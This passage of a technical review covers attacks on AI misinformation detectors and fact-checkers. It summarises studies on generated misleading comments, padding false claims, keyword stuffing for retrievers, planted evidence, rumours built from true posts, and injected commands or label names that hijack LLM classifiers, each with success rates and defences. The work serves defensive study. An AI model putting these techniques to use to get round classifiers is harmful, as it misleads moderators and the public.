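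The percentages are not flip rates, because part of each figure probably comes from articles that the detector would have labelled "real" anyway. A baseline row, presumably for articles without an attack, is already between 42% and 65%. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the totals.

These articles also had no other comments, which is the best case for the attacker. In another test on GossipCop, articles had up to 20 existing comments. MALCOM still succeeded at least 80% of the time against the known detector when the attacker added 40% as many comments as were already there, for example 8 to an article with 20. The trigger attack matched this only when the attacker added as many comments as the article already had.

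Moderators might not notice the generated comments. Le and colleagues showed people either a single comment, written by MALCOM or a human, or one of each side by side. Participants told the two kinds apart with 54% to 61% accuracy. None of these results was significantly better than guessing, but each question had between 46 and 120 responses, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to spot generated comments.

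### Comments written by language models

Attackers no longer need to train a comment generator, because they can prompt an existing language model. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) prompted three open models to read an article and write a misleading comment about it in the tone of an ordinary user. Some comments distorted facts, some used confused logic, and others appealed to emotion. Wei and colleagues note that attackers can also reuse selected comments from real users elsewhere, as in Le and colleagues' copying attack.

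The detectors were tested on two Weibo collections and RumourEval-19, an English set of Twitter and Reddit rumours. They received the original comments and then a mixture of all three kinds. The table gives F1 on one of the Weibo collections. Its final column gives F1 under the same attack after the detector had trained on malicious comments.

| Detector | Original comments | Under attack | Under attack, after training |
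|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.716 |
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |

The large language model was the most vulnerable of the four. CogniDir, Tong and colleagues' detector, encodes the article and each comment with BERT. It recovered almost completely after training. On RumourEval-19, its F1 fell from 0.822 to 0.552 and then rose to 0.812, but that test set has only 55 items.

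Emotional comments had the highest average success rate, at 28.3%, against 24.1% for confused logic and 20.6% for distorted facts. With three malicious comments, the average rate was 28.7%. However, Tong and colleagues also report a rate of 14.5% with no malicious comments, which must reflect errors the detector makes without an attack, so the comments account for about 14 points of the 28.7%.

CogniDir's training is group-adaptive, meaning that after each round it increases the share of whichever kind of comment the detector handles worst. For each kind, the program measures the accuracy a and the average loss on separate validation articles. It converts the loss into q = exp(−loss), which is the typical probability the detector gives to the correct label, and calculates

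s = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

share of training comments = (s + 1) / (sum of s + 1 over the three kinds)

Suppose the detector has an accuracy of 0.80 and a q of 0.70 on comments that distort facts, an accuracy of 0.70 and a q of 0.55 on those with confused logic, and an accuracy of 0.60 and a q of 0.45 on emotional ones. The scores are then 0.53, 0.66 and 0.72, respectively, and the shares are 31%, 34% and 35%. The 1 added to each score keeps the mixture close to even unless the detector is confidently wrong about one kind of comment.

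During training, accuracy on emotional comments rose from 0.59 to 0.82, and the gap between the best and worst kinds of comment shrank from 0.23 to 0.08. When Tong and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, F1 fell by 12 to 20 points. That loss is surprisingly large if the calculated shares usually stay near a third each.

The training and test comments came from the same three generators and the same style of prompt. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test other generators, other prompts or naturally occurring malicious comments. As with Lowd and Meek's spam filters, the recovery applies to an attacker who keeps using the same method.

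### Weighting or dropping comments

A platform can also filter comments before the detector receives them. Le and colleagues removed every comment with more than one suspicious spelling, and every comment whose topic matched the article clearly less closely than the headline did. This made two attacks that alter characters or words in a copied comment about two thirds less successful. MALCOM was trained to generate correctly spelled, on-topic comments, and these passed the filter more often than real comments did. The spelling check removed about a third of the real comments, so the filter discards much legitimate evidence while stopping only attacks that neglect spelling or topic.

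Reducing the weight of replies affects honest and malicious ones alike. If the detector averages replies, the operator could cap the weight of that average until a post has replies from, say, 20 different accounts. This removes the advantage of commenting first, but an attacker who controls many accounts would still have an advantage.

Ignoring replies prevents attackers from using them to change the verdict. Detectors like the simplified CSI can't do this because they have no other input, and others would lose whatever accuracy the replies add. A compromise is to run the detector both with and without replies. If it flags the Harrowmere item on its text alone but passes it once the replies are included, a moderator can read those replies before the platform acts on the change. Neither study tested this, but it needs no new model as long as the detector can also work from the article alone.

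### Padding a false claim with true statements

A writer can lower a detector's score by surrounding a false claim with accurate but irrelevant sentences. Suppose a detector averages its scores for individual sentences, and gives the false Harrowmere sentence 0.9 and each true sentence about the reservoir's history 0.1. Adding one true sentence lowers the average to 0.5, and adding three lowers it to 0.3, so the item passes.

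Padding dilutes the claim in a TF-IDF model because the model rescales the word values, usually by dividing each one by the square root of the sum of their squares. If padding with new words makes that sum four times as large, each original word contributes half as much to the log-odds.

BERT accepts at most 512 words and word fragments, fewer than the average news article in BODEGA contains. Unless the operator splits long articles, the detector never receives the end, so a writer can hide a false claim from it by putting enough true material first.

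Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of padding on current models in *Many Ways to Be Fake*. They had language models write 6,798 fake news articles from claims checked by the website Snopes, and a small model then revised each article in one of four ways. One revision, called fact injection, added general true statements and left the main claim unchanged. The other three added invented authorities, added invented background details, or polished the style.

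Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 detected articles with added true statements (fact injection) or a polished style less often than articles with invented authorities or details. This doesn't establish that the true statements helped the articles pass, because every article had one of these four revisions and there is no unrevised version to compare it with. Invented authorities and details also add falsehoods that a detector can find. These could have made those articles easier to catch, producing the same ranking even if the true statements had no effect.

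The results by type of falsehood provide indirect evidence. The table shows the share of fake articles that each model detected after the revising model had edited them in one or more rounds.

| Detector | Story built on a false statement | True claim, slightly altered | True claim in a false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.3% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
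| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 87.6% | 51.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning | 94.7% | 66.0% | 65.8% |

Newer models did far better, but all four missed many more articles that mixed truth with falsehood. More reasoning helped Gemini, which caught 55.2% of the slightly altered claims with minimal reasoning, but made little difference to GPT-5.1. The categories differ both in how subtle the falsehood is and in how much true text surrounds it, so dilution may explain only part of the gap. Because every article was fake, a detector that called everything fake would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't measure how many accurate articles the better models would wrongly flag.

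One defence is to split an article into claims, judge each separately and flag the article if any claim fails. True sentences then cannot lower the score of a false one. Propasafe-Hybrid already scores news sentence by sentence for propaganda. But every extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 55% of accurate articles that contain 40 claims. The operator would need a stricter threshold for flagging each claim, which would let some false claims through.

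Judging claims one by one also fails when every sentence is true and only the combination misleads. The third type of article in the table is close to this because it attaches a true claim to context from another story.

### Keywords that get a document retrieved

To fool a fact-checking system that searches for evidence, an attacker has to get a document into the search results, and that document then has to change the verdict. Keywords help with the first step, and Tamber and Lin (2025) measured how much in *Illusions of Relevance*.

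Tamber and Lin took random passages unrelated to the query and inserted either its keywords or the whole query at the start. They tested three kinds of model. A retriever represents the query and every passage as lists of numbers and returns the passages closest to the query. A reranker takes a shortlist and scores each passage together with the query. A model judge is a language model, here GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, that rates a passage's relevance from 0 to 3.

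| Text inserted | Retrievers, passage in top five | Rerankers, passage in top five | Judges, rating of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, once | 0.4–5.4% | 6.8–28.0% | 0.2–2.1% |
| Keywords, three times | 13.2–31.8% | 31.8–42.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| Whole query, once | 0.0–18.4% | 8.5–36.9% | 0.0–1.4% |
| Whole query, three times | 34.0–46.8% | 42.5–61.2% | 0.0–0.6% |

Repetition made a large difference to retrievers and rerankers but not to the judges. The figures for retrievers and rerankers aren't directly comparable, because a passage competed with the whole collection in the retriever tests but only with a shortlist of 100 in the reranker tests. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

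The judges gave high ratings much more often when an unrelated sentence was inserted into a relevant passage. With one such sentence at the start, GPT-4o rated 97.9% of the passages 2 or 3 and gave 53.2% the top score. Tamber and Lin count these ratings as successful attacks, but the passage still contains the relevant material, so a high rating may be partly right. The danger is that the attacker's sentence reaches the fact-checker along with the genuine evidence.

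These experiments measure relevance, not truth. A random passage with keywords added at the front gives a fact-checker no reason to believe the claim. But it could push the council's published figures out of the top five, which might change the verdict on the Harrowmere item from "refuted" to "not enough information".

Keyword stuffing is fairly easy to detect. Tamber and Lin trained a classifier to recognise altered passages, and it missed at most 0.5% of keyword insertions and 2.2% of query insertions. It wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.2% of unaltered passages in seven collections. A second classifier was trained the same way, except that its examples of inserted sentences were hateful. It missed up to 11.6% of query insertions and 12% to 26% of ordinary inserted sentences, and it flagged 12.6% of the unaltered passages from a collection of informal posts about finance. A filter like this needs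 testing on the kind of text the fact-checker searches.

### Planted evidence and checks on its source

Evidence that supports a false claim can do more damage than a passage stuffed with keywords. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), Du, Bosselut and Manning tested this on three systems built for FEVER. They chose claims that Wikipedia refutes or does not settle, and used Grover, an early generator of fake news, to write ten articles for each, with the claim as the headline. They then added the articles to the Wikipedia text that the systems search.

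| Evidence available | CorefBERT, accuracy | KGAT, accuracy | MLA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 73.1% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| With at most one planted sentence retrieved | 34.8% | 34.1% | 60.9% |
| With all planted articles available | 28.6% | 29.0% | 51.9% |
| Planted articles only | 21.2% | 23.4% | 29.1% |

A single planted sentence caused most of the damage to the first two systems. To test whether the damage came just from displacing good evidence, Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences with random Wikipedia sentences. Accuracy fell by about 7%, compared with a reported drop of about 30% in the attack. The content of the planted text therefore mattered much more than the loss of the original evidence.

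Verdicts were easiest to change on claims that Wikipedia didn't settle. With all the planted articles available, CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 17.5% on these claims and from 74.0% to 39.6% on refuted ones. MLA lost only about 7 points on refuted claims, so genuine opposing evidence can protect a system that retrieves it.

Ordinary web articles had much less effect. Du and colleagues added a collection of 74 million documents from English-language news, and CorefBERT's accuracy fell by less than 3 points. The systems selected sentences from this collection for only 17% of claims, compared with 65% for Grover's articles, which were each written for a particular claim.

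A planted article may really support the claim, so the final classifier was often correct that the claim matched the evidence it was given. The mistake was treating the article as reliable. Making the classifier better at comparing claims with evidence would not fix this, and could make its verdicts match planted evidence more often.

The natural defence is to check provenance, meaning where a document came from and when it appeared. A fact-checker could give the Harrowmere council's test report more weight than a page from an unknown site created the same morning. It should also avoid counting ten pages derived from one source as ten independent confirmations. Readers cannot easily filter evidence by eye. In Du and colleagues' study, workers recruited online identified only 23.6% of the machine-written evidence, and fewer than half of the passages they marked as machine-written were.

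A detector that accepts evidence only from established sources will often have none for claims about new events, and unsettled claims are the most vulnerable to planted evidence. Established sources can also be wrong or compromised. Du and colleagues mention the Croatian Wikipedia, where a nationalist bias persisted for at least ten years, and they report large drops in detector performance when they inserted generated text into existing documents. Provenance checks have to include a page's edit history, because checking only the site's name would miss such insertions.

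### Rumours built from true posts

Checking sources and facts may not catch an attacker who uses only true statements. Suppose three accurate posts report that the council tested the water on Monday, that it had released no results by that evening, and that a shop had sold out of bottled water. Together they suggest that the council is hiding something, although none of them says so.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with 1,090 rumours about six real events. Three instances of GPT-4.1-mini selected true material, arranged it into a series of posts and revised the series until it made the rumour plausible without stating it as fact. Another model read the series and reported its conclusions before it was given the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it.

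Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one case, a model was given statements that a police officer was present early in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and was later reported dead, and it accepted the claim that he was the first victim. Taking the majority verdict of five instances of a model still left acceptance between 59.6% and 75.0%. These are acceptance rates, not flip rates, so they include rumours that a model might have accepted anyway.

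Acceptance depended heavily on how the posts were put together. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, it was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% when a single prompt produced the posts. The attack is therefore much more elaborate than keyword insertion, but Hu and colleagues also ran a deletion test that resembles keyword insertion in reverse.

The study tested six small open models on 223 misleading series of posts, which were chosen because they had already succeeded against a reference model. It measured how much each post, read alone, raised a model's log-odds of answering "true". It then removed either the post with the largest effect or, as the equivalent of a control insertion, another post at random. Removing the most influential post reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the series, against 4.8% for a random post. It also lowered the log-odds by 2.73 more than removing a random post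 did, which makes the odds of "true" about 15 times smaller.

Adding the most influential posts to other series had almost no effect on the verdict. When Hu and colleagues inserted them into 349 ordinary series about the same events, the log-odds rose by an average of 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20). The posts did not work as universal triggers, because their influence depended on the rest of the story around them.

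A post that proves a claim should change the verdict, so an influential post isn't necessarily misleading. Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that raises an alarm when a series of posts strongly promotes a claim but no single post, if accurate, would establish it. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading series and 4.4% of ordinary posts arranged by date.

The monitor is less reliable when a true claim takes several posts to establish. When Hu and colleagues used the same procedure to promote 80 true claims, the monitor found a sufficient post for only 38.8% of them. Most of the others would probably also trigger the alarm, since these series promoted their claims about as strongly as the misleading series did.

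Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when models received the monitor's warning and a new option to answer "uncertain". When fictional names replaced real ones, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points, to between 68.3% and 76.8%. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour. A model that never accepted a claim would therefore have scored 66.4%, so much of the improvement may come from greater caution rather than better judgement of the evidence.

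## Words that look like instructions or name a label

An attacker can add text about the verdict, whereas comments, padding and planted evidence change the material a detector uses to judge the news. For example, the false Harrowmere item might end with a line saying that a fact-checking desk has rated it credible. The line adds nothing about the water, but a detector that receives its question and the item together may treat the line as the answer.

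### One input for the question and the text

A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT has a fixed set of output classes, and its input does not include their names as labels. If its developer used 0 for "credible" and 1 for "misinformation", the effect of the word "credible" in an article depends on the training articles, as it does for any topical word. The model processes a command to choose a certain class like any other sentence.

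A prompted language model is more vulnerable because the question and the item being checked share one text, and the model is trained to follow instructions in its input. The operator can mark where the item begins and ends, but an attacker can imitate the marks because they are also text. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore influence the detector before it starts to assess the facts.

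Typed decision models write no text, so an attacker can only move probability between the labels that the operator has listed. But those labels are in the same input as the item. Laya, an open model of this type, puts the question and the label names, each with a short description, before the text. An encoder with 421 million parameters processes everything in one pass and computes a list of numbers at each label's position, which a small additional network converts into probabilities. As in BERT, a word in the text can therefore change the numbers at a label's position, and an obvious word for an attacker to try is the label's name.

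The added text may contain a command, a label name, a claim that someone has already judged the item, or a mixture of these. Commands and bare label names rarely change the correct label, because they contain no information about the event. A claim that someone has already judged the item may change it. The line about the fact-checking desk is false, so adding it leaves the Harrowmere item false. But if someone adds to the council's accurate notice that fact-checkers have rated it false, the notice now contains a falsehood, and a detector that flags it may be right.

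News also contains legitimate claims of authority. If a sentence correctly reports that the county laboratory confirmed the council's results, it is evidence about the water, and a good fact-checker should use it. A detector that works from the text alone can't check that sentence or a ready-made verdict.

### What moved Laya's answers

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested these ingredients separately on 566 synthetic items, none of which concerned misinformation or propaganda. Each item had 3, 5 or 12 possible labels, such as positive, neutral and negative for the sentiment of a message. A language model wrote the texts and labels, and a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the files the items came from.

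Khan and P applied 81 programmed edits to every item and attacked six versions of Laya. They mainly compare the released model, which classified 74.7% of the unaltered items correctly, with a fine-tuned version, which classified 87.1% correctly. The fine-tuning data contained 2,818 synthetic examples, including 109 with a sentence meant to steer the label.

The attacker targeted one particular wrong label for each item. The table gives the share of items initially classified correctly that received that label after the edit. This measure is stricter than a flip rate because changes to other wrong labels do not count.

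| Added text | Released model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| A command that names no label | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| The label name alone | 22.2% | 7.1% |
| The label's description, without its name | 25.1% | 16.6% |
| A sentence denying that the label is the answer | 31.9% | 3.4% |
| A harmless sentence that mentions the label name | 40.4% | 13.8% |
| Commands that name the label | 49.6–59.3% | 24.1–36.3% |
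| Claims that someone has confirmed the label | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The unrelated word, inserted as a control, hardly ever produced the attacker's label. With the released model, the label name alone produced it for more than a fifth of the items. A sentence stating that the label was *not* the answer did so even more often, so the released model was evidently matching words in the text to label names, mostly regardless of what the sentence meant. The fine-tuned model mostly handled the negation correctly.

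Khan and P conclude that the label name makes the attack work. Their evidence shows that a command needs to name a label, but this is almost true by definition, because a command that names no label gives the model no reason to prefer the attacker's label over any other wrong one. Measuring the command's contribution requires holding the name constant. In the released model, a harmless sentence with the name succeeded on 40% of items and the commands on 50% to 59%, so most of the effect did not require a command. In the fine-tuned model, the harmless sentence succeeded on 14% and the commands on 24% to 36%, so the command accounted for about half the effect. However, the first six rows each test a single wording, and wording matters a good deal. Success on the fine-tuned model ranged from 27% to 45% across five commands that all named the label.

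Khan and P predicted that the bare name would achieve at least half the success of the best command they used in designing their defences. The name fell well short, with a success rate of 22% against the command's 66% in the released model, and 7% against 37% in the fine-tuned one. The most effective edit imitated the format of a model's own output and succeeded on 85.6% of items in the released model and 60.6% in the fine-tuned one.

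Developers can't rely on careful label definitions to prevent such errors, and attackers gain little by tampering with them. When Khan and P appended sentences to the description of the attacker's label, some of them ordering the model to choose it, the attacks succeeded only about 2% of the time on average in both models. This result agrees with the finding in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* that a label's name can outweigh its written definition. This is a serious weakness in propaganda detection, where the label is shorthand for a list of techniques.

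Attack success rates varied widely among the other versions of Laya. Averaged over five families of added sentences, the rate was 55.8% for the released model and 51.1% for a second public release. It was 31.2% for the fine-tuned version and 29.5% for a repeat of the same training, so chance differences in training account for little of the variation. The rate was 21.6% for a version trained on data in several languages and 2.7% for one trained on 761 additional examples containing fixed commands.

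Edits that worked well on the released model also tended to work well on the fine-tuned one. The rank correlation across 45 edits was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. Keeping a fine-tuned version of a public model private therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can test edits on the public version.

### Position, repetition and language

Insertions worked best at the end of the text. A single sentence imitating a model's final answer had a success rate on the released model of 35% at the start, 46% in the middle and 51% at the end. On the fine-tuned model, the rates were 12%, 24% and 30%.

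Repeating the sentence made it less effective. With one, two, four and eight copies, the success rate was 51%, 49%, 43% and 44% on the released model, and 30%, 25%, 21% and 18% on the fine-tuned one. Khan and P had predicted an increase, and suggest that the repeated sentence looks less like content and more like noise. In Tamber and Lin's tests, however, repeating keywords made retrievers much more likely to select a passage, so repetition can help an attack at the retrieval stage of a fact-checking system and weaken it at the next.

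Position had the opposite effect for long additions. When Khan and P added 300 words that named the label and quoted its description, the attack succeeded on 50% of items if the words came before the text and on 14% if they came after it. Laya accepts at most 512 words and word fragments, so a long passage at the start may push part of the real text past that limit, though Khan and P did not test this explanation.

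Length alone also caused errors. Adding a hundred words of neutral boilerplate after the text made both models misclassify about 17% of the items they had previously classified correctly, though the new label could be any of the wrong ones. An experimenter who compares a long inserted passage with a single control word would wrongly attribute some of these errors to the label name.

The fine-tuned model was most vulnerable when an English sentence was inserted into non-English text. These attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time on average, compared with 30.4% on the four English sets used to set thresholds and 12.7% on a set with 12 labels new to the model. The sets also differ in their labels and number of options, so language may not fully explain the gap. Still, anyone who runs one detector on posts in several languages should test insertions in each language.

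### Commands and label names on other models

Not all models share Laya's sensitivity to label names. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how six decision models respond to three kinds of command and to plain repetition of a label name. Its 1,232 test cases include spam filtering and unsafe content detection, but not misinformation. The table shows the share of initially correct decisions that changed to the attacker's label when the command or repeated label name was added to the text under review.

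| Model | Direct command | Command to check the answer | Command in a note | Label name repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 20.3% | 30.1% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| KEV | 7.9% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| AutoTrust | 35.7% | 30.0% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| OpenJEV | 40.7% | 46.9% | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Bosun | 25.2% | 16.8% | 14.0% | 31.9% |
| Liquid D1 | 4.5% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 7.6% |

The repeated label name worked better than any command on KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1, and worse than every command on the other three. The largest difference was on OpenJEV, with 46.9% for one of the commands and 6.2% for the repeated name. Testing only commands could therefore make Bosun look safer than it is, and testing only label names could do the same for OpenJEV. The comparison didn't include an unrelated word as a control, so some of the smaller figures may reflect the effect of adding any text at all.

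Claims of authority need a separate test. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added fixed wordings to 240 texts from 16 decision tasks, none of them about misinformation, and tested them on seven models. A claim that the decision had already been made succeeded up to 57 times as often as an explicit command, but a ratio can be this large simply because the command almost never works. The wording of the claim also included the same command, so the comparison shows how much the claim adds to a command, not what it does alone.

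On the released Laya model, claims succeeded on 62.5% of items, only slightly more than the better set of commands. Khan and P also cite an earlier study of Jev in which one appended opinion changed 12.1% of decisions and the strongest command changed 10.1%, a statistical tie. An opinion is much harder to filter out of news than a command, because columnists, politicians and readers all state opinions about what is true.

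### Filters, further training and deleted label names

Khan and P divided their edits into familiar families, which could be used to design defences, and unseen families, which were kept for testing them. For the first defence, they wrote a rule-based filter based on the familiar families and finalised its code before running any of the unseen ones. The filter deletes sentences that match a list of typical phrases, removes one kind of invisible character, replaces some look-alike letters and collapses words repeated three times.

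In front of the fine-tuned model, the filter reduced the success rate of familiar commands and label names from 22.9% to 6.5%, a relative cut of 72%. On unseen commands, imitated outputs and claims of authority, the rate fell only from 36.8% to 27.0%, a relative cut of 27%. Testing the filter only on the attacks it was written for would have made it look nearly three times as effective as it was on new ones.

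A broader filter, which Khan and P wrote with all the families in mind, lowered the second figure to 15.5%. Neither filter measurably reduced accuracy on unaltered items. News would be a harder test, because the broader filter deletes sentences that name a label together with a claim about the answer. If the labels are "true" and "false", it might delete the Harrowmere council's statement that the rumour about its water is false, which is the most useful sentence in the notice.

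Khan and P also replaced the label names with letters such as A, B and C, so that a label name in the text would no longer match any label. The attack's success with unseen sentences fell from 60.7% to 42.9% in the released model and from 36.8% to 26.0% in the fine-tuned one. Renaming helps only in part, probably because each label's description still gives its meaning.

Further training worked much better. Khan and P started again from the released model and trained it on the 2,818 examples plus 761 more. In the control version, the 761 were plain copies of existing examples. In another version, the same copies contained edits from the familiar families. Unseen sentence attacks succeeded on 33.4% of items in the control and 3.4% in the version trained on attacks. The version trained on attacks was 1.9 points less accurate on unaltered items, but this difference could be due to chance.

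The improvement extended well beyond the wordings in the training data. Training on familiar commands alone cut unseen sentence attacks by 30.0 points, and training on inserted label names alone cut them by 29.1. Even training on neutral boilerplate, with no command or label name, cut them by 15.8 points. This may be because the model learned to give less weight to anything added around the main text. A news detector trained this way could give too little weight to corrections and denials, which often appear in the last paragraphs of articles. The study would not have detected this problem because its texts were short and synthetic.

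Further training gave little protection against edits to individual characters. The original fine-tuned model lost 72% of its correct answers when an invisible character was inserted after every letter, a larger loss than any added sentence caused. Such edits break words into unfamiliar fragments, and the losses correlated closely with the number of fragments. For a group of unseen edits consisting of character tricks and boilerplate, further training reduced the losses only from 25.4% to 20.2%.

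The last defence looks for suspicious texts without changing the model. The program classifies each text, deletes every label name from it, classifies it again and measures how far the probabilities have shifted. If the first classification depended on an inserted name, the shift should be large.

Khan and P measured how well this works by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means every attacked text scores higher than every clean one, and random scores would give 0.5. Suppose three clean texts score 0.00, 0.02 and 0.40, and two attacked texts score 0.10 and 0.50. The attacked text at 0.10 scores higher than two of the clean texts, and the one at 0.50 scores higher than all three. The attacked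 text therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

On the fine-tuned model, deleting the label names gave an AUROC of 0.95 for successful attacks with unseen sentences. It was 0.46, no better than chance, for character edits and neutral boilerplate, because these usually contain no label name to delete.

An operator who uses the score as an alarm has to choose a threshold. Khan and P set one that gave a 5% false alarm rate on four of their sets. On the remaining two, which had new labels or other languages, it caught 67% of the unseen attacks with a false alarm rate of 8%. On a platform where attacks are rare, most of its alarms would therefore be false.

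In a misinformation detector, the check would also run on honest texts that depend on a label name. If the labels are "true" and "false" and the program deletes "false" from the council's denial, only an unfinished sentence about unsafe water remains, so a large shift would be normal. An operator could reduce the problem by choosing label names that rarely occur in news, but none of these studies tested this.

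### What several attempts do to a defence

All these figures are averages over fixed wordings, but an attacker can keep trying wordings until one works. Khan and P simulated this by taking, for each item, the best of several wordings chosen at random from a set of 34, and then the best of all 34.

| Version of Laya | One wording | Best of 5 | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 39.6% | 76.1% | 93.9% |
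| Fine-tuned | 23.2% | 53.9% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with the rule-based filter | 18.1% | 48.6% | 84.2% |
| Trained on familiar attacks | 5.3% | 15.0% | 57.9% |
| Trained on familiar attacks, with the broader filter | 2.8% | 9.5% | 34.6% |

After 34 attempts, the rule-based filter made almost no difference. Further training still helped, but the attacker succeeded on more than half the items. Thirty-four attempts is within Przybyła and colleagues' limit of 50 per text, and this attacker only needs to learn whether each post passed. The search is also crude, so a program that generated new wordings, or a universal trigger found on the public model, might do better.

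Khan and P tested one model design with small sets of handwritten edits, and they make no claim about hosted services or models that generate text. They expect the ranking of attacks and defences to hold elsewhere better than the percentages will. The ranking may still change, though, because the relative strength of commands and label names varied across other decision models.

### Why a low-confidence alarm misses hijacks

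An operator may prefer a way to flag possible insertions without running the detector a second time. The simplest is to send an item to a person whenever the detector's highest label probability is low. This seems reasonable if the inserted words push the detector toward one label while the rest of the text pushes it toward another.

In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on AG News, a collection of news articles on world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. The model had to name each article's topic, so the study doesn't measure how models judge credibility. For each of 200 articles, they chose a wrong topic at random and added text naming it. They used five kinds of text, placed before the article, after it or in a separate notes field. An insertion counts as a hijack if the model changes its answer to the attacker's topic.

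The five systems were gpt-6-luna (a commercial typed decision service), Bosun's open model, the general language models Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and an older kind of zero-shot classifier based on entailment between sentences. They were 78% to 90% accurate on unaltered articles. The added text hijacked 15% to 54% of the answers, depending on the system.

The suspicion score was 1 minus the top probability. On four of the five systems, it ranked hijacked answers above clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. On Bosun's model, which was hijacked most often, the AUROC was 0.55, close to chance.

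Yao and colleagues then set an alarm to go off for at most 5% of clean articles and sent 200 new articles with a plain note claiming that editors had confirmed the wrong topic. The alarm missed 67% of the hijacks on gpt-6-luna, 51% on Kimi-K3 and 70% on Qwen3.8-Flash. These percentages are rough because there were few hijacks and few articles used to set the alarm. The alarm missed 87% to 97% on the other two systems.

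A model's top probability can rank most hijacked answers below most clean ones and still make a poor alarm. Suppose a model gives 94 of 100 clean articles a top probability of 1.00 and the other six 0.65, while every hijacked answer gets 0.80. Each hijack is less confident than 94 of the 100 clean answers, so the AUROC is 0.94. But an alarm that went off at 0.80 would also go off for the six least confident clean articles, which is more than the 5% allowed. The alarm can therefore go off only below 0.65, where it catches no hijacks. The real systems behaved similarly. Most clean answers were nearly certain, but a few were much less so, and those few put the alarm's threshold at a top probability of 0.62 to 0.70.

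When the inserted text was also designed to keep the model's reported confidence high, the alarm missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks on gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. Laya gave confident wrong answers even when the text was not designed to keep confidence high. After an unseen command, the fine-tuned model's hijacked answers had a median top probability of 0.97, and 69% were above 0.9.

Yao and colleagues then asked each system whether the article was about the topic it had just chosen, and compared the probability of "yes" with the original probability. On AG News, ranking articles by the disagreement between the two was never detectably better than ranking them by low confidence, and it requires an extra question.

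The ranking also got worse on a harder task. The AUROC for low confidence was 0.81 to 1.00 on encyclopedia entries from four easily separated categories, where the systems were at least 96.5% accurate. It fell to 0.44 to 0.75 on Yahoo Answers questions from four overlapping categories, where accuracy was 71% to 77.5%. Misinformation and propaganda labels probably resemble the harder task, because even a good sentence-level propaganda detector makes many mistakes and has many borderline cases. If so, ordinary hard cases would use up most of the false alarms that a low-confidence alarm is allowed.

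*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) gives some idea of how useful these probabilities are without an attack. It tests Jev and Laya on hate speech, offensive language and breaches of platform rules. Jev's confidence was not consistently calibrated, but in several settings it was good enough to select posts for human review. Laya's confidence was less useful for finding errors. A moderator might reasonably use Jev's confidence to find ordinary mistakes, but stopping an attacker is a different purpose.

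### Instructions aimed at fact-checkers

The closest direct tests use language models that check claims against retrieved documents, and the attacker plants an instruction in a document rather than in the claim. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with planting false evidence. It used 100 claims from each of four collections covering general knowledge, health, science and climate, and gave the models ten retrieved passages per claim. An attack counted as successful only if it reversed the verdict between "supported" and "refuted", not if it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

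Planted instructions reversed 14% to 50% of verdicts by Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the collection and the number of planted passages. For two other models, the range was 4% to 24%. These rates depend on both whether the system retrieves a planted passage and whether the model then acts on it. The comparison includes no harmless planted passages, so it does not show how many verdicts would have changed without the instructions.

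Planting more instructions usually weakened the attack. Across the three models and four collections, five planted passages did worse than one in 10 of 12 comparisons. With Llama, success on the general-knowledge claims fell from 39% with one passage to 14% with five. This matches the effect of repetition on Laya, though the models and tasks are very different. By contrast, planting more false evidence made the attack stronger. Wu and colleagues' own method, which generates false evidence for each claim, reversed 43% to 58% of Llama's verdicts with one passage and 73% to 85% with five.

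The fact-checker's written explanation offers some protection. Wu and colleagues argue that inserted instructions often fail to produce a coherent explanation for the verdict the attacker wants. A moderator who reads the explanation might notice that it doesn't fit the verdict. A typed decision model gives no explanation, so it lacks this protection.

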